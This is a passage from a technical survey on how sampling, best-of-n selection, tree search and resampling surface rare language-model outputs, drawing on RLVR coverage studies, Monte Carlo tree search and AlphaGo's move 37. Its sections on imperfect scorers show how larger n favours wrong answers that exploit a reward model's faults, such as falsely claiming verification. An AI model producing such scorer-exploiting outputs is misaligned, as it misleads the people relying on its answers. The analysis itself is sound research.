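In a test on only two competition problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, comparable to those of its own more typical answers. In contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised coverage throughout, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the smaller model would rarely have found.

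Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that coverage counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a sample only if its answer was correct and another model approved its reasoning. With this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 samples on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The difference was small on easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on one with many physics problems.

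But lucky guesses can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Wen and colleagues' result depends on a learned judge, which might give the base model lower scores because its writing is less tidy.

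*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good explanation for the loss of coverage. Training usually draws about eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success probability is 12.5%, so at least one of 256 samples would almost certainly be correct already. Further training on that problem can't raise coverage, and it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

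Chen and colleagues also found problems that the trained model could solve but the base model had missed in all 256 samples. These gains did not show in the average because the trained model lost more problems than it gained. When they trained only on problems with no successes yet, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This works without any correct answers to reinforce, because making the sampled wrong answers less likely shifts probability to everything else. But many common training methods make no update when every answer to a problem fails. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports seven kinds of physics problem where none of about 8,500 samples each earned a reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

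Training often makes the solutions harder to start without erasing them. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. From early to late in training, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions found in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. When they supplied only the first number and operation of a neglected type of solution, the late model's success rate with that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. A longer prompt or stepwise search might therefore recover solutions that repeated sampling no longer finds.

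Evidence from agents, models that use tools over several steps, is more favorable to training. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at questions that require two searches. Where the second search depended on the first, the trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. The counts were the same where the searches were independent. Combined, that is a split of ten to two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the trained model gained three questions and lost three.

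The gains were larger in *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of models that write formal specifications for programs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems the model solved within 256 samples from 85.7% to 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier model did not, and missed one that the earlier model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training produced new solutions or made rare ones more common.

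Other work found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified abilities the base model already had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model had solved all of them within 64 samples, and it got them right 23.5% of the time on average, so these solutions were not rare. Much longer training did bring modest improvements in reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities as debated.

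Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A problem that a base model solves with probability one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples, so training that makes it solvable may look like it created a new ability. Since a model gives nearly every possible text some probability, a "new" solution can only be one that was previously too rare to reach. The evidence suggests that short training on mathematics mostly makes moderately rare solutions common and some rarer ones unreachable, while training for agents and formal tasks can make some solutions reachable for the first time. In both cases, a solution's probability before training is a poor predictor of its probability afterwards.

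### Proof checkers and imperfect tests

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. If any sample contains a valid proof of the right statement, the checker finds it, so any increase in coverage also improves results. Test suites for code are less reliable because they run a program on a limited number of inputs and may miss mistakes that appear on others.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. In two of these problems, which involved collections with no fixed order, some faulty repairs passed whenever the order happened to be right. Removing the problems with inconsistent tests made little difference to the result. In CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, the tests also rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

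One school mathematics problem had a wrong answer in the answer key. Llama 3 70B Instruct never produced that answer in 10,000 samples, and this was the only problem it was marked as failing. The smaller 8B model did produce the wrong answer and got credit for it. With enough samples, a weaker model can score higher because it makes the mistake that the scorer rewards.

Wrong outputs that a checker accepts are called false positives. As with the imperfect proof-checking program in an earlier section, they can outnumber the correct outputs, and drawing more samples does not help. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the user keeps the first program that passes. The chance that it is correct is

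$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. With $f = 0.1\%$, an accepted program is correct 91% of the time if the model solves the problem once in 100 samples, but only 9% of the time if it does so once in 10,000.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, found that weaker models had higher false positive rates on two programming benchmarks. They concluded that a weak enough model could not match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy, however many times it was resampled. The power law makes the problem worse because, at 10,000 samples per problem, most of the newly solved problems have success probabilities around one in 10,000. In the example above, ten wrong programs pass for every correct one at that probability, so reported coverage can keep rising while most of the additional "solutions" are wrong.

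### Why the highest score favors errors

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer or which are correct. Brown and colleagues tried one on competition mathematics with Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of three selection methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Two of the methods used the reward model, and the third picked the most common answer, so it couldn't select a correct answer that was rare.

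A scorer that is right on average can still badly overrate the response with the highest score. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and a response can win because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or both. The winner's error therefore tends to be positive, even if errors average zero across all samples.

For example, suppose response quality and scoring error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the top-scoring response's lead in score over an ordinary sample is then error. With a thousand samples, that response's true quality is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the response a perfect scorer would select. More samples still improve the selected response, but by less than they would with a perfect scorer.

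Increasing $n$ makes the selected output worse when extreme scorer errors are more common than extremely good outputs. This is likely for tasks with a right answer, because no answer can be better than correct, but a scorer can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. Once the samples reliably include a correct answer, drawing more only adds chances for a wrong answer to outscore it.

### A rare fault against a common right answer

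Suppose a model gives a correct answer once in 100 samples. Once in 10,000, it gives a wrong answer that exploits a fault in the scorer, such as a confident statement that the answer has been verified. The scorer ranks these faulty answers highest, correct answers next and all others below. Best-of-n returns a faulty answer whenever the samples contain one, and a correct answer when they contain a correct one but no faulty one:

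$$P_n(\text{fault}) = 1-(1-10^{-4})^n$$

$$P_n(\text{correct}) = (1-10^{-4})^n - (1-10^{-4}-10^{-2})^n$$

| Samples | Correct answer | Faulty answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 62.8% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | practically none |

At 10 samples, the most common result is one of the other wrong answers. At 100 and 1,000 samples it is a correct answer, and at 100,000 it is a faulty answer. The chance of a correct answer peaks at 94.6% with about 460 samples, but the average score and coverage keep rising with more samples, so a developer who watched only those two figures would see steady progress.

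A larger $n$ surfaces whatever the scorer ranks highest, including rare outputs that exploit its faults. For best-of-n to work well, $n$ should be well above one over the probability of a correct answer and well below one over the probability of an exploit that outranks it. No such range exists if the exploit is more common than the correct answer. If an exploit with probability $10^{-4}$ outranks the one-in-a-million class of the running example, best-of-n returns a member of the class at most 0.37% of the time for any $n$.

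Small tests can miss such a fault. A developer who tries best-of-100 on 50 similar prompts has a 60% chance of never seeing it, but if the product then uses best-of-10,000, most of its answers will be faulty. One remedy is for a person to read further down the ranking. Among 100,000 samples, about ten faulty answers rank at the top and a thousand correct ones rank directly below them, so someone who can recognize a correct answer would find one quickly.

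### How to keep larger n from doing harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality declines when selection relies too heavily on an imperfect scorer. They trained reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgment. For best-of-n, they fitted the change in the larger model's score with

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

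where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, which the previous section's formula gives for each $n$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, or four times the divergence. If quality peaked at 100 samples, for example, the fitted curve would put it back at its starting level at around five million. This describes a gradual decline on average over many prompts, and a single common fault can do harm much sooner, as in the table above.

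Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can get worse once $n$ passes a critical value. With the right $n$, it can do as well as any method, but only if no good output needs its probability amplified too much. If the amplification needed is moderate on average but very large for some outputs, best-of-n can fall short even with the best $n$.

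They also found a limit that applies to every method of selection. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples and $C$ the average amplification needed to produce the desired outputs. In the worst case, the true quality of the chosen response falls short of the desired outputs by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

For a one-in-a-million class, $C$ is a million. A scorer might be perfect on a scale from 0 to 1 except for one response in a million, which it misjudges by the full range. Its error $\varepsilon$ is only 0.001, but the worst-case shortfall is 0.25. The responses it misjudges may be the ones that matter, so a scorer's accuracy on typical outputs is very weak evidence of how well it can pick out a rare one.

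Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the average amplification of the outputs it returns. Once $n$ is large enough, further samples do no harm, because the penalty limits how much more likely any output can become. They proved that with a suitable penalty strength, the method achieves the best possible guarantee. In tests on school mathematics with a learned reward model, best-of-n improved at first, then got worse as $n$ grew, while InferenceTimePessimism did not decline.

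Suppose the scorer in the faulty-answer example gives faulty answers 1, correct answers 0.9 and all others 0. With a penalty of the right strength, the ideal distribution weights each output's original probability by its score. It returns a correct answer 98.9% of the time and a faulty one 1.1% of the time, however many samples are available. Correct answers dominate because they were a hundred times as common to begin with. If the penalty is too weak, the distribution returns only faulty answers, as best-of-n does with very large $n$. The user has to choose the strength, and as with soft best-of-n, a strong penalty also limits how often rare correct answers are returned.

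*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) reports that best-of-n with a learned reward model was still widely used in November 2026. The paper's method stops sampling when the expected gain in score no longer justifies the extra computation and delay. This may keep $n$ low enough to avoid some faults, but the decision depends only on the score, so a high score obtained by exploiting the scorer also counts as a reason to stop.

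## How stepwise search reaches very improbable sequences

Choosing among n complete responses can make an output at most n times as likely. If the scorer chooses among partial responses and the model continues from the winner, this limit grows exponentially with the number of times it chooses. With the compute needed to generate ten ordinary responses, a search can then produce an output that a trillion samples would probably not contain. This works only if the scorer can recognize a promising beginning, which is often difficult.

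### Blockwise best-of-n

In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n continuations of a few tokens each, and the scorer picks the best. The model then writes n continuations of the chosen continuation, and the process repeats until the response ends. Ordinary best-of-n is the special case where one block holds the whole response.

Beirami and colleagues also bounded the KL divergence of this procedure from the base distribution. The log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its blocks. Each block is the winner of a best-of-n contest, so on average it adds at most the amount that the formula in an earlier section gives. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens and blocks of $B$ tokens,

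$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{B} \right\rceil\right]\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

The first factor is the average number of blocks in the responses that the procedure produces.

Take a response of 50 blocks and n = 10. Choosing among ten whole responses means generating 500 blocks of text, and it allows a divergence of at most 1.4 nats, or 2 bits. Choosing among ten continuations at every block also means generating 500 blocks, but it allows up to 70 nats, or 101 bits. Whole-response best-of-n would need about $10^{31}$ samples to have the same bound. (The costs are equal only in tokens, because the scorer has to make 500 judgments instead of ten.)

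The largest possible amplification grows in the same way. Selection can make each block at most $n$ times as likely, given the text so far. A response's probability is the product of these block probabilities, so selection over $T$ blocks can make the response at most $n^T$ times as likely. In the example, this limit is $10^{50}$, compared with 10 for a choice among whole responses. The same limit applies to a class of outputs, although no probability can exceed 1.

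### Six choices of one in ten

Suppose a response belongs to the one-in-a-million class of the running example only if the model makes six successive choices correctly, and it makes each of them correctly one time in ten. The scorer recognizes a correct choice as soon as the model has made it. With $n$ candidates per step, at least one is correct with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, and the search succeeds if this happens six times in a row:

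$$\left(1 - 0.9^n\right)^6$$

| Candidates | Chosen at every step | Chosen among whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 46% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 97% | 0.005% |

Both methods generate the same number of tokens in each row. With 20 candidates, the stepwise search has an amplification of about 459,000, compared with 20 for best-of-20. Reaching 46% by choosing among whole responses would require about 615,000 of them.

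The search can also keep sampling at each step until the scorer accepts a candidate. This takes ten candidates per step on average, or 60 generated steps in total, whereas sampling whole responses until one is correct takes an average of six million steps. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar gap for a model that writes $D$ random bits when the only acceptable output is a string of zeros. Sampling whole strings takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls to the model on average, while checking each bit as it is generated takes $2D$.

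### When the output class is rare too

Since almost every long text has a negligible probability, a very improbable search result is not remarkable in itself.

If a scorer ranked continuations by a number computed from their letters and unrelated to their meaning, blockwise best-of-10 would still use nearly all of its 101 bits and produce text that the base model practically never writes. But the responses would be about as accurate, polite or funny as before, because the search would amplify particular strings without amplifying any class of response that a reader cares about.

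Now suppose that each of the 50 blocks is independently formal or informal with equal probability, and the scorer prefers formal ones. The base model writes an entirely formal response with probability $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$. Blockwise best-of-10 picks a formal block 99.9% of the time, so 95% of its responses are entirely formal. The best of ten whole responses typically has about 30 formal blocks. Under the base model, entirely formal responses are rare as a class, as well as individually, because every block has to be formal.

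To judge whether a class of outputs is rare, one must define the class before looking at the output and add up the probabilities of everything in it. If a theorem has a thousand six-step proofs, each with a probability of one in a million, the class of correct proofs has a probability of one in a thousand. A few thousand ordinary samples would find one without search.

### What the step scorer has to know

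The six-step calculation assumed that the scorer can judge every step. If it can judge only the last step, the first five choices are random, and a search with 20 candidates per step succeeds 0.0009% of the time. That is less than half the success rate of best-of-20 with the same number of tokens, because the search uses most of its tokens on alternatives that the scorer can't distinguish.

In some tasks, a partial output gives no clue whether it will lead to a valid one. Botta and colleagues constructed a task in which the model writes $D-1$ random bits, then a last bit that makes the string invalid unless the first $D-1$ match a secret sequence. Without a step scorer, every algorithm needs on the order of $2^{D-1}$ calls to the model, which is no better than plain sampling. For 21 bits, that is about a million calls.

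They also proved that generating an acceptable output can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is easy. One such task is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. A perfect step scorer would make this task easy, so computing its scores must be hard. In general, then, a perfect step scorer may not be quick to compute.

A useful score for a partial response is the chance that the base model, continuing from that point, will produce a response in the class. This chance is called the value of the partial response, and a scorer that computes it is called a value function. A scorer that only checks whether a response in the class is still possible is less useful, because it may approve a beginning that the model would complete correctly once in a billion tries.

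True values also keep the relative frequencies within the class intact. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use the fact that one can sample exactly from the target distribution $\pi^*$ by choosing each step $y_h$ according to its base probability times the value $V$ of the result:

$$\pi^*(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) \propto P(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,V(y_{1:h})$$

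Suppose a model writes two random bits, and the class is the strings with at least one zero (00, 01 and 10). A filter on whole strings returns each a third of the time. A step filter that accepts any bit that can still lead to a string in the class accepts either first bit, so it returns 10 half the time and 00 and 01 a quarter of the time each. Botta and colleagues describe this distortion for strings of any length. Starting with 0 has a value of 1, because every completion is in the class, while starting with 1 has a value of 1/2. Weighting the first bit by these values makes it 0 two-thirds of the time, which restores the equal shares.

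With exact values, the compute this sampling needs depends on the largest amplification that any single step requires, not on the amplification of the whole output. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the largest single-step amplification can be 2 when the amplification of the whole output is $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

Exact values are rarely available, so developers often estimate them with rollouts, letting the model finish a partial response several times and counting the successes, or they train a scorer on such counts. For a rare class, these estimates take many rollouts. After one correct step out of six, the base model completes the other five once in 100,000 attempts. Telling a correct first step from a wrong one therefore takes around 100,000 rollouts per candidate, or a million for ten candidates, which is as many as plain sampling needs. Stepwise search saves effort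 only if the scorer has information that a few success counts can't provide. For example, it might have learned from easier problems what progress looks like, or it might be able to give partial credit to failed attempts.

### Small errors over many steps

A scorer that is right at nearly every step can still fail over a long response. Suppose it picks a good continuation 95% of the time when one is available, and a single mistake ruins the response. It then gets through six steps without a mistake 74% of the time, 50 steps 7.7% of the time and 200 steps 0.0035% of the time.

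Scoring each step can tolerate a much higher false acceptance rate than scoring whole responses. In the running example, a checker of finished outputs needs a false acceptance rate below one in a million. If a step scorer instead accepts every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, and a tenth of the candidate steps are correct, then an accepted step is correct 92% of the time and about 60% of finished responses belong to the class. An exact check at the end can discard the rest.

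The scorer's errors can also distort the output without breaking the rule it enforces. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the target is text without any c. If the scorer overrates every partial text ending in "a" by 10%, the search writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. No single choice looks suspicious and no c ever appears, but over 100 letters, the text of only a's becomes about 105 times as likely as it should be. The total distortion grows with the square root of the length until the actual and intended outputs barely overlap.

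In their second example, the score reflects every token except the latest one. Every candidate for that token therefore gets the same score, and the search samples from the base distribution as if there were no scorer. A search that can backtrack can still use the score, because a low score at one step means that the token chosen at the previous step was a poor choice.

Botta and colleagues let their search erase the last few tokens when the scorer rejects a partial output. Rohatgi and colleagues proved guarantees for a more careful version called VGB, which randomly adds a step or removes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the step scores are within a constant factor of the true values and the score of the finished output is exact, VGB samples from the target distribution with any desired accuracy. Its running time grows with the square or cube of the output's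 length, which is far better than exponential growth but still requires a lot of computation for a response of thousands of tokens.

In the six-step example, one could notice a wrong turn even without such a method. The scorer accepts about one candidate in nine on the right path, but only one in 100 after it has accepted a wrong step. If the acceptance rate suddenly drops, an earlier step was probably wrong.

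### Beam search and tree search

Beam search keeps $N$ partial responses at once. At each step it writes $K$ continuations of each, scores all $NK$ results and keeps the best $N$. A correct continuation that the scorer ranks third can thus be kept until later steps show that it is correct. The scores may come from a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps, or from the base model's own probabilities, as in the copying of *Harry Potter* described earlier. Each step can multiply a string's probability by up to $K$, so the departure from the base distribution can again grow exponentially with the number of steps. The responses it keeps also tend to share most of their text.

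Tree-of-thoughts search works with longer units, such as a paragraph of reasoning or a partial plan. According to the overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), the model itself evaluates each candidate thought, and the search moves through the tree level by level, branch by branch, or with a version of Monte Carlo tree search. This shifts the outputs toward reasoning that the model rates highly. If the same misconception affects both how the model writes thoughts and how it evaluates them, the search will amplify it.

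Monte Carlo tree search can return to earlier steps and try other continuations. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) summarizes the four operations it repeats. The search follows the existing tree to a promising partial response, adds new continuations, has the model finish one of them, and uses the finished response's score to update every node on the path back to the start. Some versions skip the third operation and score the partial response directly with a learned value estimate.

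The rule for going down the tree balances high scores against neglected branches. A common form, given by Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, picks the branch $s$ with the highest

$$\frac{W(s)}{m_s} + c\,P(s)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m_s}}$$

Here $W(s)/m_s$ is the average score in the branch, $m_s$ the number of nodes in it, $m$ the number of nodes below and including the branching point, $P(s)$ a prior weight and $c$ a constant. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.6 over 20 nodes and another has 0.5 over two. With equal priors of 1/2 and $c = \sqrt{2}$, the formula gives 0.88 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so the search explores the second next. Once both branches have enough nodes, the choice depends mainly on their average scores. The search returns a finished response with a high score, so its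 output shifts from the base distribution toward responses the scorer rates highly, and this shift increases as the tree grows.

On problems of moderate difficulty, these methods often fail to beat best-of-n. Cinquin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its process reward model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 got 72.7% right on average, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither search differed from best-of-8 by a statistically significant amount, but both generated many more tokens. A search that always extended the highest-scoring partial response, wherever it was in the tree, got only 46%.

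The step scores were the weak point because their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scorer was therefore least reliable when the search made its first choices. For 79.8% of the problems, at least one of eight ordinary samples was correct. Most of the problems therefore had common solutions, which left even a perfect search little room to improve on best-of-8, so the result provides little evidence about rare solutions.

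Miyamoto and colleagues compared methods under the same three limits of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. The table gives average accuracy over the three limits.

| Problems and step scorer | Model | Repeated sampling | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, learned scorer | Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Hard mathematics, learned scorer | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.6% | 64.5% |
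| Hard mathematics, learned scorer | Qwen3 32B | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Physics, rollouts checked against the answer key | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Physics, rollouts checked against the answer key | Qwen3 32B | 24.0% | 32.6% |

With the learned scorer, which mostly gave scores near the top or bottom of its scale, tree search did slightly worse than sampling whole responses. In physics, where the scorer completed each partial solution five times and compared the results with the correct answer, tree search did much better. The comparison is unfair because the correct answer isn't available for an unsolved problem, and because the token limit covered extending the tree but not the scorer's completions. Still, it indicates how much a search can gain from good step scores. A variant that explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing promising solutions as tokens run out also beat repeated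 sampling in mathematics, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

Stepwise search may be better suited to tasks with several distinct actions. *TSR* (2026) used search to collect training attempts for agents on WebShop, a simulated online store. In paired tests, beam search with rollouts did better than best-of-n 18.9% of the time, did worse 9.2% of the time, and tied in the rest. Beam search also used more computation in training, so the comparison doesn't show which method does better with the same amount of computation.

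### Resampling methods

Search algorithms usually look for the highest-scoring sequence, whereas resampling methods are designed to sample from a specified target distribution, such as the tilted distribution from earlier sections.

Sequential Monte Carlo resembles the splitting and weighted ensembles described earlier, but its aim is to obtain a response rather than to estimate its probability. It extends a population of partial responses together, weights each by its score and from time to time draws a new population in proportion to the weights. In the six-step example with a perfect scorer, a population of 20 succeeds 46% of the time, the same rate as blockwise best-of-20. The output follows the target distribution if the population is large enough, but a small population often ends up as near-copies of a few partial responses that scored well early.

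Markov chain methods keep revising a complete response, as Dorman and colleagues did to reach hard-to-read stories. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduced, likewise cuts the current response $y$ at a random point and has the base model finish it. It accepts the new version $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

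where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly reward counts, and the last factor corrects for the choice of cutting point.

QAlign scores only complete responses, but it needs rewards that rise gradually. Suppose the reward in the six-step example is the number of correct steps before the first mistake, and the chain rejects every version with a lower reward. To improve, it has to cut right before the first wrong step, which happens one time in six, and then get that step right, which happens one time in ten. Each improvement takes about 60 revisions, so the chain reaches the class after at most about 360 on average. If the reward is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, the chain searches through ordinary responses with about as little guidance as plain sampling.

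More steps bring QAlign's samples closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas a larger n in best-of-n continues to favor higher scores. The fixed target protects against a faulty scorer but also limits how much QAlign can amplify rare outputs. It weights each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, so if rewards vary by at most $R$, no output becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as in the base distribution. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $R = 5$, that limit is about 22,000, so a class of outputs with a base probability of one in a million could reach a probability of at most 2.2%.

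With 1,024 samples per question, QAlign averaged 67.1% on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, compared with 53.5% for best-of-n with the same reward model. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the most common answer in its chain, or the most typical response for open-ended tasks. Choosing the most common answer from ordinary samples gave 62.3%. Someone looking for a rare correct answer would have to keep the highest-scoring response instead, which would make the result more vulnerable to scoring errors.

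Power sampling does without a reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the base probability of every complete response to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto P(y)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was ten times as likely as another becomes 10,000 times as likely. The algorithm adds one block of tokens at a time. After each block, it repeatedly regenerates the text from a random earlier position and accepts or rejects each result according to the model's own probabilities.

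Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution without regard to what follows. Suppose a response can begin with "a", which leads to one full response with probability 0.44, or with "b", which leads to two with probability 0.28 each. At temperature 0.5, the model starts with "b" 62% of the time, because the total probability of "b" is 0.56, which is more than 0.44. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ starts with "a" 55% of the time, because $0.44^2$ is more than $0.28^2 + 0.28^2$.

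Power sampling can make a rare class common if its individual strings are unusually probable. Suppose a one-in-a-million class consists of a single string, and all other responses have probabilities near $10^{-20}$. With $\alpha = 2$, each probability is squared, so the string has a weight of $10^{-12}$, all other responses together have a weight of $10^{-20}$, and the string appears almost every time. It might be a memorized passage or an endlessly repeated syllable. A correct proof that the model could word in very many ways, each very improbable, would not become more common and might become rarer.

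Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and sometimes beats it on other tasks. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaced the revisions with sequential Monte Carlo and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It is doubtful that either algorithm samples from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that a population of 64 partial responses shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, and that only six distinct beginnings were left by the end. With a large $\alpha$, the revision method accepted almost only text that was more probable than the text it replaced.

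Talwar and colleagues compared *Power-SMC* with simple blockwise selection, which starts 16 responses, then keeps the four most probable every 64 tokens and copies them. On 500 competition mathematics problems, an untuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature, 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 70.0% with blockwise selection. On graduate-level science questions, blockwise selection scored two to three points below *Power-SMC* for most of the models, and below ordinary sampling for two of the three. They conclude that the gains in mathematics come from selecting probable text, whether or not it follows the power distribution.

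They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. The version based on the untuned model ended up writing responses that were far too short, because a short text has fewer probabilities to multiply and so tends to be more probable as a whole. The cruder samplers had avoided this problem only because they never got close to the power distribution.

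## Discoveries made by search over model proposals

Most of the experiments so far used problems with known answers, but in a few famous cases a generator and a scorer produced a Go move that surprised experts or a mathematical object that broke a record. To judge whether selection surfaced something rare, we need to know how improbable the result was for the generator, how many proposals it took and what scored them, but all three are available for few cases.

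### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked the commentators. Shortly after the match, Google announced that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's current page about the program, *AlphaGo*, gives the same chance "of being used", without mentioning humans. This is misleading because it sounds as if AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play the move.

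*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that played a few months earlier. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict strong human players' next moves, and it predicted 57% of them correctly in games it had not seen. The network gives every legal move a probability, which is presumably the source of the one-in-10,000 figure.

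A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then trained the value network to predict the winners of games that the improved copy played against itself, using 30 million positions from separate games. The value network could therefore learn that a position was good even if human players rarely reached it.

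AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, the method described in the previous section. In AlphaGo's version, the bonus added to a move's average score is proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The scores mix the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

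If every move had the same average score, the search would try moves in proportion to $P$, and it would first try a move with a probability of one in 10,000 after about 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo also adjusted the temperature of $P$, so the real number would differ. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so a move with such a low $P$ can become the most-tried one only if its average score stays above those of its rivals. The search chose move 37 because the scorer rated it highly, despite the low probability it got from the model trained to imitate humans.

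The hard part was recognizing that the move was good, since proposing it took no skill. With 36 stones on a board of 361 points, a player who picked a free point at random would choose this one about once in 325 tries, which is about 30 times the estimated rate for human players.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, credits the value network alone for move 37, because the fast simulated games used a policy trained on human moves. That doesn't quite follow, since the simulated games start after the move and could favor the resulting position even if their policy would never have chosen the move itself. Bailey argues more convincingly that a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might not have played move 37, because its games against itself might never have explored such moves.

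A probability of one in 10,000 is also less remarkable than it sounds. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each have that probability, a human will play one of them 2% of the time, so such moves could easily occur several times in a game. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he found without a computer and which helped him win. Both moves stand out because they were very good as well as rare, and the probability measures only their rarity.

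### FunSearch and the changing prompt

Go has a few hundred possible moves at each turn, whereas a mathematical construction may require a long series of unusual choices. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs that build such constructions. One of its targets was the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from an $n$-dimensional grid, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges).

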